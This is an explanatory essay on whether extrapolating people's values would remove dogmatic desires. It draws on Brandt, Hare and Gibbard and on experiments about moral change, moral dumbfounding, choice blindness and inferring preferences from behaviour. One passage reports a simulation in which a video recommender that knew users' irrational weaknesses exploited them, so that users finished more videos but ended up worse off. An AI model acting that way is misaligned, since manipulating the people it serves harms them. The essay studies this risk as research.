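The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts and logic could be used to criticise even the desires people have for things in themselves. He called his procedure for doing this "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading because Brandt didn't mean any treatment that therapists offer.

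In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings to mind the available facts relevant to a desire, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Brandt calls the desire irrational if this would make it fade, and rational otherwise. The former believer might remind himself, whenever someone serves him pork, that it is ordinary meat and that his friends eat it without harm. After enough dinners, he might stop feeling queasy.

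Brandt excluded artificially induced states, such as relaxation, and anything that might bring in another person's values, including evaluative language, rewards, punishments and the "prestige of someone". A therapist therefore couldn't cure the man's queasiness by telling him that all the best people eat pork, because that would replace one authority with another.

Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire that the procedure should weaken:

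- Some desires depend on false beliefs, such as wanting a career only because of a mistaken idea of what the work is like.
- People pick up others from parents, teachers or friends, although their own experience would never have produced them.
- A person may generalise from an untypical example, as when someone fears all dogs after one bite.
- Early deprivation can exaggerate a desire, so that someone who grew up hungry can't stop hoarding food.

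An aversion to pork that a child learned from his parents' say-so is one of the desires people pick up from others. Therefore, at least if the treatment works, Brandt's procedure covers desires left over from dogma, which correcting a person's current beliefs would miss.

Sennett doubts that it does, and calls Brandt's account "unworkable" in its present state. A man who eats compulsively may know exactly what he is doing to his health and still want to eat. If no amount of vivid reflection weakens the desire, Brandt's definition makes it rational. Brandt accepted this, even for desires that people learned so firmly in early childhood that nothing can remove them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to remove dogma. Children often learn religious taboos early, and the more thoroughly their parents indoctrinate them, the more likely the resulting desires are to count as rational.

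Sennett points out that Brandt never argues for having only two categories. We could instead call a desire irrational if the facts weaken it, rational if they create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they make no difference. This fits the compulsive eater better. But a stubborn taboo and a father's love for his daughter might then both be non-rational, so the procedure would no longer give us a reason to keep the love and remove the taboo.

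The psychological evidence is also less helpful than Brandt hoped. He relied on research into therapies, but many of these combined information with techniques such as relaxation, so it is hard to tell how much the information did by itself. Drugs and conditioning can change desires too. Sennett argues that if a desire's response to facts shows that it is subject to reason, its response to a drug could just as well show that it is really a matter of chemistry.

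Norman Daniels, another philosopher whom Sennett discusses, suggested using more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. That might deal with the compulsive eater, but somebody would first have to decide which desires were clearly mistaken, which is what the procedure was supposed to determine.

The consistency test avoids part of this problem because it can remove a want that hasn't faded. It would remove Tomas's wish to punish heretics if he rejected the reasoning behind it, however firmly his parents had taught it to him. But it might then remove something he would still want after any amount of reflection, so supporters could no longer describe the result as a simple prediction of what he would come to want. And it could do little about the former believer's queasiness, because "I just don't like pork" is the same kind of reason as "I like mangoes".

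### Experiments on changing moral views

How much people change when someone challenges their moral views is partly an empirical question. The available experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few months, much less time than extrapolation would allow. The researchers also didn't ask any participants to give up obedience to a scripture.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested the effect of a counterexample in two experiments. Participants strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that people should do whatever produces the best overall result. They then considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it wrong to follow that principle. Afterwards, they revised their belief in it, and the change lasted for hours. A believer who encounters a monstrous command might weaken his rule of obedience in the same way, although an abstract principle probably matters less to most people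 than a religion they grew up with.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, studied something closer to the universal reading. They used John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. One group first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the six they would be, then judged the ordinary version. A control group judged only the ordinary version.

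Across seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Huang and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning led people to favour the greater good more often. They found the effect in the classic dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between charities. They also ruled out some other explanations, including that any exercise in taking another person's perspective would have the same effect.

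The three researchers later worked with Regan Bernhard and Netta Barak-Corren to apply the method to the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their paper, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), reports a first study with 414 participants and a replication with 1,276. Older people generally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but they supported it after imagining that they didn't know their own age. This supports the earlier result, although a study by an independent team would be a better check.

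But becoming less selfish doesn't necessarily bring people's views closer together. Michael Kurschilgen ran a laboratory experiment, summarised in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, in which some participants stated their moral views as if they didn't know their own position. They behaved less selfishly, but their judgements of fairness became more polarised, because people who valued equality and people who valued efficiency moved further towards their own ideals. Tomas's wish to enforce the pork taboo isn't selfish, so thinking impartially might only make him more determined to enforce it.

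The most detailed evidence about behaviour comes from campus restaurants at the University of California, Riverside. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned philosophy students an article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The students discussed the argument in class. About half of the classes also began with an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms.

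Of the 730 students in the analysis, only 113 had used their student cards to buy food on campus. Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared these students' receipts with those of 226 students who were not taking the courses. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat.

| Group | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison students | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| Reading and discussion | 29.8% | 25.1% |
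| Reading, discussion and film | 29.6% | 20.9% |

The decline without the film was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it is less certain than the overall effect. The opinion results were clearer. Among the 518 students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, an average shift of 0.43 standard deviations. The film had no detectable effect on opinions.

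The experiment replicated a 2020 study of 1,143 students by the same researchers. In that study, meat purchases fell from 28% to 25%, with no change in a comparison group that studied charitable giving. Jalil and colleagues found a similar decline among economics students, who learned about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. But by the end of the academic year, their meat purchases were roughly back to the original level.

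Other people's views had some influence too. Students whose teaching assistants said they were vegetarian agreed more with the case against meat than those whose assistants said they were not. Opinions still shifted in the second group, so the effect can't all have come from deference to a vegetarian teacher. When the researchers invited students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, the proportion who agreed ranged from 5% to 79% between classes. In one class, a student stood up and announced they would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

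The students' new opinions were only modestly related to what they bought. Among those who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, 20% of later purchases contained meat, compared with 26% among those who didn't agree. Many students seem to have accepted the conclusion but still wanted to eat meat. An extrapolation based only on their stated views would therefore overestimate how much their wants had changed.

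Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students taking a moral philosophy course at Princeton and a control group of 62 students who were not taking it. Over the semester, the philosophy students' views on 12 controversies, including abortion and the death penalty, changed by about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than those of the control group.

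Students who came to rely less on intuition were more likely to change their views. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident, but were no more likely to change their views. If this applies more widely, reflection changes people's views largely by making them doubt their gut reactions. Tomas bases his view of heretics on a text, so learning to distrust his gut might not change that view, and further deliberation could just make him more confident that the text is right.

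## Finding a person's real reasons

The first run of the test relied on Tomas's own explanation that he obeys "because it is the book". But people are often wrong about why they want things. If the test starts from the wrong chain of reasons, it will keep or remove the wrong wants even if its other steps work well. An AI could ask people for their reasons, infer them from behaviour, or build a model of how each person thinks.

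### Asking

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students. An interviewer told them about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The interviewer then argued against the students' reasons for disapproving, mainly by pointing out that nobody was harmed.

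At the start, 20% of the students thought the siblings had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32% did. The rest still disapproved, and many people who hear the story end up saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement you can't support with reasons. Haidt told The Believer (2005) that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". If so, asking Tomas for his reasons might only show how he explains himself.

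Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that people do have reasons but stop mentioning them under pressure. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for there being no bad consequences.

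The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 21 changed their verdict when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, but the average number of reasons they picked from a list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

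In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left for their verdict. Of 53 students, 14 believed the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said the act was not OK. In interviews, one explained he had only meant that society disapproves, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one remained dumbfounded.

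One in 53 is probably too low, because this method counts any suitable reason people agree to as their own. McHugh, McGann and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Reasons or Rationalisations* with two friends, John and Pat. Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!", although the crowd had nothing to do with his decision.

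Their first study, with 110 people, suggests that this happens with moral principles too. Twenty-two people said Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, but 12 of them had also given answers that Royzman's method would treat as a reason to condemn the act. McHugh and colleagues therefore credited people with a reason only if they also mentioned it in their own words. Of the 52 people who had no reason by this standard, eight said the act was wrong but they couldn't think why. In a larger study of 502 people, McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied the harm principle elsewhere, and 69 of the 345 people without a reason said the same.

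When McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) set out to measure the effect in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, the original interviews had not been peer reviewed or directly replicated. In two of their studies, 20% and 16% of participants gave a dumbfounded response. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but much less common than the original interviews might suggest, in which 68% kept their disapproval. Its frequency also depends on how hard the interviewer presses participants and what counts as a reason.

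*Reasons or Rationalisations* also asked 111 people about activities that might harm those who take part, and specifically about boxing and contact sports such as rugby. Only one person applied the principle that risking harm is wrong in all three cases. On the all-instances reading, almost everyone who condemned Julie and Mark for risking harm would therefore fail the consistency test. But, as McHugh and colleagues allow, they might have had a narrower principle in mind, perhaps about harm within families, and a person can have a consistent principle without being able to state it.

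The test could therefore remove a want because the person who holds it argues badly. Suppose two patients object to a hospital selling their records. One is a lawyer, who says that nobody should use private information without consent and applies this to banks and employers too. The other says, "It's just wrong." She might be responding to the same thing, but only the lawyer has given a reason that can pass the test. The circumstances of the interview could also matter. In a later paper, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), McHugh, McGann and colleagues report that people may offer fewer reasons when their minds are busy with something else.

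The test can just as easily make the opposite mistake and pass someone whose stated reason isn't his real one. Tomas has a cousin who also wants the authorities to punish heretics because the book commands it. Unlike Tomas, the cousin went to law school, and he argues that heresy leads to riots, that he wants peaceful streets, and that he would punish anyone whose preaching led to riots. His chain of reasons ends in something he wants, and he accepts the rule in every case. He therefore passes, even if he would be just as keen to punish a heretic in a town that had never had a riot.

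### Defending answers they never gave

The cousin needn't be lying. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed how easily people can produce sincere reasons for a view they have just rejected. They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard and asked how strongly they agreed with each of its moral statements. When participants turned the page, a slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

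The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers, including the two altered ones. In all, 69% failed to notice at least one change, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The researchers use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice.

Many people see merit in both sides of a question about surveillance, so some participants may have given reasons they found persuasive. A quick rating on a clipboard is also a much weaker commitment than decades of obeying a holy book, so the experiment gives little reason to expect Tomas to defend heresy if someone switched his answers. But it does show that a sincere and coherent explanation is poor evidence of what led someone to a view. Because the consistency test checks for coherence, it would be especially vulnerable to invented explanations.

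Extrapolation includes perfect self-knowledge, and a Tomas who fully understood himself wouldn't invent reasons. But an AI can't predict what that Tomas would say unless it already knows the facts about him that he would come to know, so it still needs some other way to find his real reasons.

### Watching what people do

Behaviour is harder to misrepresent than opinions. The students in the meat-ethics experiment could say that factory farming was wrong, but their receipts showed what they bought for lunch. Behaviour alone, though, doesn't show what someone was trying to achieve.

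Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem with three terms:

- A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's good reasoning, biases and mistakes.

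The equation p(R) = π means that someone who wants R and reasons according to p will behave as π specifies. An AI can learn π by watching people, but it has to infer p and R from π.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money. She calls.

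A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want to win the money and be judging his hand from the cards, which suggest that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she is judging his hand from his confidence and calls because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, but both explain her call.

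More observation alone can't settle what Alice wants. If she saw that Bob had the tens and still called, most of us would conclude that she wanted him to win, but this assumes that she understands the rules and is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without some assumption about how she reasons, even complete knowledge of her behaviour rules out no reward function. The proof is that for any reward function R, there is a possible planner that ignores R and produces Alice's behaviour anyway.

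That planner is absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. But absurd explanations can be very simple. These three fit everything Alice does:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |
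| Ignore the reward and produce her usual behaviour | 0 for everything | She doesn't want anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A computer can work out Alice's behaviour from any explanation that fits her by applying the planner to the reward function, so the explanation's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. Each explanation in the table needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as any explanation that fits her can be.

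A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their conclusion but don't prove it.

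They do show that simplicity can't separate a realistic explanation from its opposite. Suppose p and R describe Alice correctly. Define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Now give the reversed planner the reversed reward function:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

This explanation implies that Alice wants the opposite of everything she really wants and acts against those wants. It predicts exactly the same behaviour as the true explanation, and its program is longer only by the instructions for reversing the signs. Someone could choose a programming language in which the true explanation is shorter, but they would already have to know which explanation was true.

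People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One example in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Other normative assumptions concern people's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be free of unconscious prejudice. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex to write out by hand.

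With reasonable assumptions, an AI might predict quite well that Tomas wants mangoes. The consistency test is more demanding because it assesses his reasoning as well as his wants. If the AI attributes Tomas's obedience to R, it is a want like any other, but if the AI attributes it to p, it could be a flaw in his reasoning that extrapolation should correct. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so the programmers' assumptions could determine, before the test begins, whether he keeps his religion.

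Even the correct reward function R would record only how much a person wants to avoid something, not why, and the test needs the reason. For example, a man who avoids pork because he hates the taste and a man who avoids it because of a command might both rate pork at −1.

Collecting this information is also risky, because an AI that had mapped every bad argument that works on Tomas would know how to manipulate him. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos and tries to get people to watch them to the end. When the system knew both the users' preferences and their irrational weaknesses, users finished about 77% of its videos but were left worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. A version that chose the video each user would like best scored about +3, although users finished only 46% of its videos. The harm is unsurprising, because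 Gorman and Armstrong assumed that people gain nothing when a system exploits their weaknesses, but that assumption is plausible.

### What makes a reason the real one

Alice's behaviour can't show whether she wants the money or Bob, but looking inside her head might. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program would know which she wanted, provided that labels such as "card estimate" meant what they appeared to mean. The parts of a brain have no labels, so someone studying it would have to work out what each part represents.

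Even if an AI could do that, it would still need to know what makes one of a person's many thoughts about a want the reason that supports it. That reason could be defined historically, as the thought that caused the want, or counterfactually, as a thought without which the want would disappear.

A person's historical reason for doing something, which led her to start, can differ from her counterfactual reason, without which she would stop. Suppose a woman takes up running because a magazine claims that it prevents colds. Ten years later she runs every Sunday with two friends and has forgotten the magazine. If her friends moved away, she would stop. Her historical reason is the claim about colds, but her counterfactual reason is her friends' company.

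The counterfactual definition seems better for the consistency test, because it would be unfair to take away the runner's Sunday runs over a bad article that no longer has anything to do with them. The historical definition is more useful for catching invented reasons. Tomas's cousin wanted heretics punished years before he thought of riots, which is good evidence that riots aren't his reason. It isn't proof, because a reason found later can replace the original, as the runner's friends replaced the article. A dogmatic want can stop depending on its original reason in the same way.

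The counterfactual definition has a problem when a person has two sufficient reasons for a want, as many believers do for opposing murder. They would still oppose it if they lost only their belief in God's command or only their sympathy for the victims, so neither reason seems to support the want. The obvious solution is to remove reasons in groups as well as one at a time. If they would still oppose murder after losing either reason, but not after losing both, then each reason can support the want on its own.

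It is also hard to know whether a reason is really gone. The Julie and Mark interviews are a rough version of the counterfactual test, since the interviewer removes the harm and checks whether the disapproval remains. Royzman objects that the students never believed the harm was gone. An AI that simulated Tomas without one of his reasons would have to make sure the simulated Tomas no longer had it, and hadn't merely agreed not to mention it.

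It isn't clear what removing the reason "because it is the book" would involve. The AI could imagine Tomas learning that the printer had bound the wrong text, but then he would just find the right one. It could imagine a Tomas who grew up in another religion. He wouldn't obey the book, but he might also have different friends, a different job and no daughter. Or it could delete only Tomas's respect for the book, but that is very close to deleting the want itself. "Because I want it" would fail in the same way for mangoes. The three changes give different answers, and nothing about Tomas seems to determine which is correct, so for reasons at the end of a chain, there may be no fact for the AI to find.

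### Interviews that take the reason away

For derived wants, the counterfactual definition at least suggests a practical question. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) proposes interviewing people about what they pay attention to when they make choices, why, and how they would feel if those reasons no longer applied. Someone who speaks carefully at work because the boss fires imprecise speakers would presumably relax if she learned that her speech had no effect on her job. But someone who is honest with friends might want to stay honest even if she could get the same benefits without opening up to them. Edelman takes this as a sign that honesty is part of what she thinks friendship is, and counts it as one of her values.

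Edelman says that such people usually give scattered reasons and feel that they have only begun to discover the benefits. If so, a test that requires a tidy chain of reasons may do worst on the things people care about most. The interview also relies on people's predictions of their own reactions, so it has some of the weaknesses of simply asking them. The paper is a draft, and the sample interview promised in its appendix is missing. Edelman reports that the different signs of a value "almost always coincide", but gives no data.

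Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman later used a language model as the interviewer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they tried the method on 500 Americans, using divisive questions such as how an AI should advise someone considering an abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well. That is encouraging if the goal is for people to trust the method, but it doesn't show that the interviewer found their real reasons, since many people in the clipboard experiment accepted answers they had never given.

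Predicting what people will say is a more objective check. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) used two-hour interviews to build a language-model imitation of each of 1,052 people. The imitations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But Alice's poker game shows why accurate prediction isn't enough. A model could predict every answer Tomas gives and still be completely wrong about why he gives it.

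A more convincing test would be for an interviewer to predict which fact would make someone give up a want, and for researchers to then show the person that fact and wait to see whether they give it up. This could work well for a parent who opposes a vaccine because of a false rumour, but not for Tomas's obedience, which doesn't depend on that kind of belief.

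## Dogmatic wants that can pass the test

Tomas's obedience failed the first run because his last answer was "Because it is the book". Suppose he thinks about it for another week and instead says, "I just want to." He isn't obeying to get something else, and he no longer claims that the book's command is a reason in itself. His wish to obey is now a final want, like his wish to eat mangoes.

Tomas may be describing a real motive. A man who has said the same prayers every morning for forty years may have started because his parents told him to and continued because he loves saying them. An AI that understood Tomas perfectly might find that he, too, obeys because he loves to.

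### The second run

The own-want and all-instances readings gave the same results in the first run, and they agree again here.

| Want | Last answer in the chain | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating mangoes | "I want to" | Survives | Survives |
| His daughter's flourishing | "I want her to" | Survives | Survives |
| Medicine on the doctor's word | "I want to be well" | Survives | Survives |
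| Obeying the book | "I want to" | Drops | Survives |
| Neighbours keeping the taboo | "I want to obey the book" | Drops | Survives |
| Punishing heretics | "I want to obey the book" | Drops | Survives |

On the own-want reading, every chain now ends in something Tomas wants for its own sake. On the all-instances reading, his rule is "because I want it", which he also accepts for fruit and music. Irena's rival book is no longer a problem for him, since someone who likes mangoes needn't like pears. He wants the taboo and the punishment again because they are means to obeying the book, and nobody objects to means-end reasoning.

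The weaker form of the universal reading gives the same result. Tomas can agree that Irena has a reason to obey her own book, and that heretics have a reason to run. He no longer has to accept punishment for himself, because he has stopped offering the book as a justification. The stronger form still causes him trouble, because every heretic's wish to stay out of prison gives Tomas a reason too. But those wishes can only outweigh his want, not rule it out, and his want might even outweigh them in a town with two heretics and ten thousand zealots.

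Supporters of the test might doubt that Tomas means what he says. They could ask whether he would take a pill that removes any want overnight. He might happily use it to stop wanting mangoes, since he would then have no reason to buy any. He would probably refuse to use it to stop wanting to obey the book, because he thinks he would still have to obey it. If so, his wanting to obey can't be his whole reason for obeying, and his original answer was closer to the truth. But he would also refuse to use it to stop caring about his daughter, because she would still need him. A rule that disqualified his obedience on these grounds would also disqualify his love for her.

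### When wanting is enough

If "because I want it" is always a good enough last answer, a dogmatic want passes the test whenever someone wants to obey the dogma for its own sake. The test would then remove the obedience of a believer who obeys reluctantly, out of duty, and keep that of an enthusiast, who may be more dangerous to heretics. If that answer isn't always good enough, wants about mangoes and daughters also need a further defence, and supporters of the test have to supply it.

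Pleasure doesn't work as a criterion. Tomas wants his daughter to flourish after he is dead, when he will get no pleasure from it, and many believers enjoy obeying. Harmlessness is more promising, because it would allow the want for mangoes and exclude the want for punishment. But it would exclude the latter on the grounds of harm rather than inconsistency. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as harm, and Tomas may think that heresy harms everyone who hears it.

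Supporters could instead ban any final want to do what somebody else says. This would exclude obedience directly, but it would also rule out the want of a widow who prunes the roses exactly as her husband taught her. She knows there are better methods, but she wants to do it his way for its own sake. An exception for her would need to distinguish a husband's instructions from those of a holy book, which brings back the problem of deciding what people may want.

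### Wants with a dogmatic past

A more careful proposal is to judge final wants by their history and exclude any that began as obedience to an authority. Tomas may love obeying now, but he started because someone told him to, so this rule would exclude his want.

In *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, Kelley adopts the principle that nobody can show a logically consistent desire to be unjustified "solely on the basis of its causal origin". Kelley treats this as a constraint on a family of theories and doesn't prove it, so a supporter of the test could reject it. But ordinary examples count in its favour. Tomas may have first eaten a mango because his mother ordered him to finish his plate, and many people learned to give to charity from a sermon.

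Research on people who leave their religion suggests that such cases are common. The Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* reports that the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and a colleague found that earlier studies grouped all non-religious people together. Van Tongeren calls those who used to be religious "dones".

In *Religious residue*, Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues compared formerly religious people ("dones") with people who were still religious and people who never had been. Their first study covered about 3,000 people in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. The dones tended to fall between the other two groups in how they thought, felt and behaved. The researchers also used a survey that followed more than 30,000 New Zealanders over time. People who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than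 to stop, which the researchers interpret as a lingering effect of the religion.

Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that plenty of non-religious people volunteer too. Volunteering may be an important part of anyone's identity, and so hard to give up whatever they believe about God. The study also couldn't randomly assign people to lose their faith, so those who lost it may already have been different from those who kept it.

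One Spanish experiment found no such residue. *Religious Pro-Sociality?* reports how 766 people played games that involved sharing or entrusting money. Non-religious people gave away less than members of a religion. The researchers also compared two groups of non-religious people to see whether values pass from parents to children, and found no difference between them. They suggest that recent events in people's lives may matter more than their early education, but call for more work on this unusual group.

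Religion may also influence people who don't believe in it. In *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal*, Gervais and colleagues (2025) used a standard task from experimental philosophy to study intuitions about religion and atheism. They found that even atheists in largely non-religious societies intuitively favoured religious belief.

If religious residue is real, a rule that excludes wants with dogmatic histories would remove a former believer's wish to volunteer, and few people would want to lose that wish. The rule would also be very hard to apply, because an AI would have to trace tastes and loyalties back through childhood. But volunteering is very different from persecuting heretics, so these studies are weak evidence about whether cruel wants also last.

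### Surviving full information

Kelley suggests a condition that applies to every want, whatever its history. Like Brandt's procedure, it counts a thing as good relative to a person if they would feel some positive motivation towards it after considering enough facts that no others would reverse the feeling. These facts include theological ones, so if God does punish people for eating pork, Tomas should be told.

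This approach deals with the dilemma by accepting that wanting something is never enough to justify it. Tomas's desire for a mango can be defended because he would probably still want one after learning more about mangoes. The same defence applies to his concern for his daughter, so neither needs special treatment.

Whether obedience passes depends on the believer. A man who secretly hopes for a reward might lose interest in obeying if he learned there was none. Tomas hopes for no reward, and he already knows that his parents taught him to obey, so it isn't clear what fact would make him stop wanting to. Kelley accepts that any internally consistent desire might turn out to be justified. He also allows that our nervous systems may prevent thinking from changing what people want for its own sake. In that case, every final want would pass, and requiring full information would remove only mistakes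 about how to get things.

### Faith that protects itself

Full information also requires people to absorb it. In a 2012 online exchange about CEV, one participant argued that extrapolated values are special because they would stay consistent however much a person learned. A critic replied that a desire to fill the world with paperclips would stay consistent too. The critic also noted that some people openly value not changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Such people might not reach their supposed final values within the lifetime of the universe, and they would be unhappy if an AI acted on those values in the meantime.

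The defender suggested that the AI might time its changes to match people's progress. The critic objected that the AI might never do anything if it waited for everyone to reach their final values, and would no longer be following CEV if it acted on the values they had reached so far. The defender was willing to ignore people whose minds were so incompatible with truth, and proposed keeping them happy in a simulation. But nobody in the exchange had evidence that such people were rare, or even a minority, and the defender conceded that the burden of proof was on CEV's supporters.

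A belief can include a simple reason to dismiss evidence against it. Suppose Tomas's book says that God will test the faithful with convincing arguments against it. A historian then shows him that a forger wrote the verse about heretics. Tomas remembers the warning and concludes that this is one of the tests. He would see better evidence as a harder test, so every refutation of the book seems to confirm its prediction.

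Such attitudes can also have secular sources. Jean-Paul Sartre described the antisemite as someone who has chosen hatred as a kind of faith and decided from the outset to give little weight to reasons. He may agree to debate out of politeness, but he doesn't intend to let it affect him.

An AI could extrapolate Tomas's preferences in two ways. It could simulate showing him the historian's evidence, but he would dismiss it. Or it could give the simulated Tomas the true belief directly. That would make him better informed, but only by overriding the way he forms beliefs, which he cares about and would not agree to change. The phrase "if we knew more" doesn't specify which method the AI should use.

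Tomas wouldn't want Irena to treat every argument against her book as a test of faith, and he would be horrified if the engineer who inspects the local bridge treated cracks that way. His rule for handling evidence therefore fails the all-instances reading, unless he can name a relevant difference. The consistency test succeeds here because it identifies a fault in his reasoning without assuming that his book is false.

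But this succeeds only while Tomas claims to be reasoning about facts. He could admit that the historian is probably right and say he would rather not think about it, just as a happily married man might decide not to read his wife's old letters. His wish to keep his faith would then be another final want.

### Hare's fanatic

In the first run, the universal reading removed Tomas's wish to punish heretics unless he would accept the punishment himself. R. M. Hare's fanatic would accept it. In "Toleration and Fanaticism", a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) distinguishes people's interests, which concern what they want for their own lives, from their ideals, which concern what sort of person or society is best, whatever anybody wants.

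Hare's main example is a committed Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews. Universalizability means he must accept that others should kill him too if he turned out to be Jewish. Most Nazis would surely abandon the principle then, but a fanatic would agree that he should be killed. He has applied his principle to everyone, including himself, and Hare had no further argument from consistency that could move him. Hare offered the reassurance that very few people are like this.

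The fanatic left a gap in Hare's larger argument. As Coetzee (1992) explains, Hare claimed in *Freedom and Reason* that the logic of moral language, together with facts about what people want, requires rational agents to adopt utilitarian solutions to moral disputes. He later tried to close the gap in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he argued that fully understanding another person's suffering involves wanting, just as strongly as they do, not to suffer like that in their place. A fanatic who understood millions of victims in this way would have to weigh all those wants against his ideal. The ideal could prevail only if he cared about it to an almost unimaginable degree, and Hare accepted that it should prevail in that case.

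The argument is powerful if understanding someone's pain produces a want of equal strength, but it may not. A torturer can understand very well how much his victim wants him to stop, and be pleased about it. The argument also requires adding people's wants together, as the stronger form of the universal reading does, and a fanatic can be consistent without agreeing to that.

### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

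The fanatic at least thinks he is right. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who makes no such claim and whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. He doesn't obey anyone, so his aim involves no appeal to authority that could fail the test, and he passes without having to restate anything.

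In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard describes a coherent eccentric who harms only herself. She would rather starve to death than lose her very thin figure. She knows what starvation will do to her and has no wish to prefer anything else. Most people would think something had gone badly wrong with her, but it is hard to find a contradiction in her preferences.

Sharon Street, another American philosopher, accepts what these cases seem to imply. She thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, and that valuing things doesn't in itself require everyone to start with the same values. A perfectly coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people. Street thinks this is less shocking than it sounds, because such a person would be far stranger than any human tyrant, and the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him. In 2026, writers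 still disagreed about whether actual rulers and zealots are anything like him.

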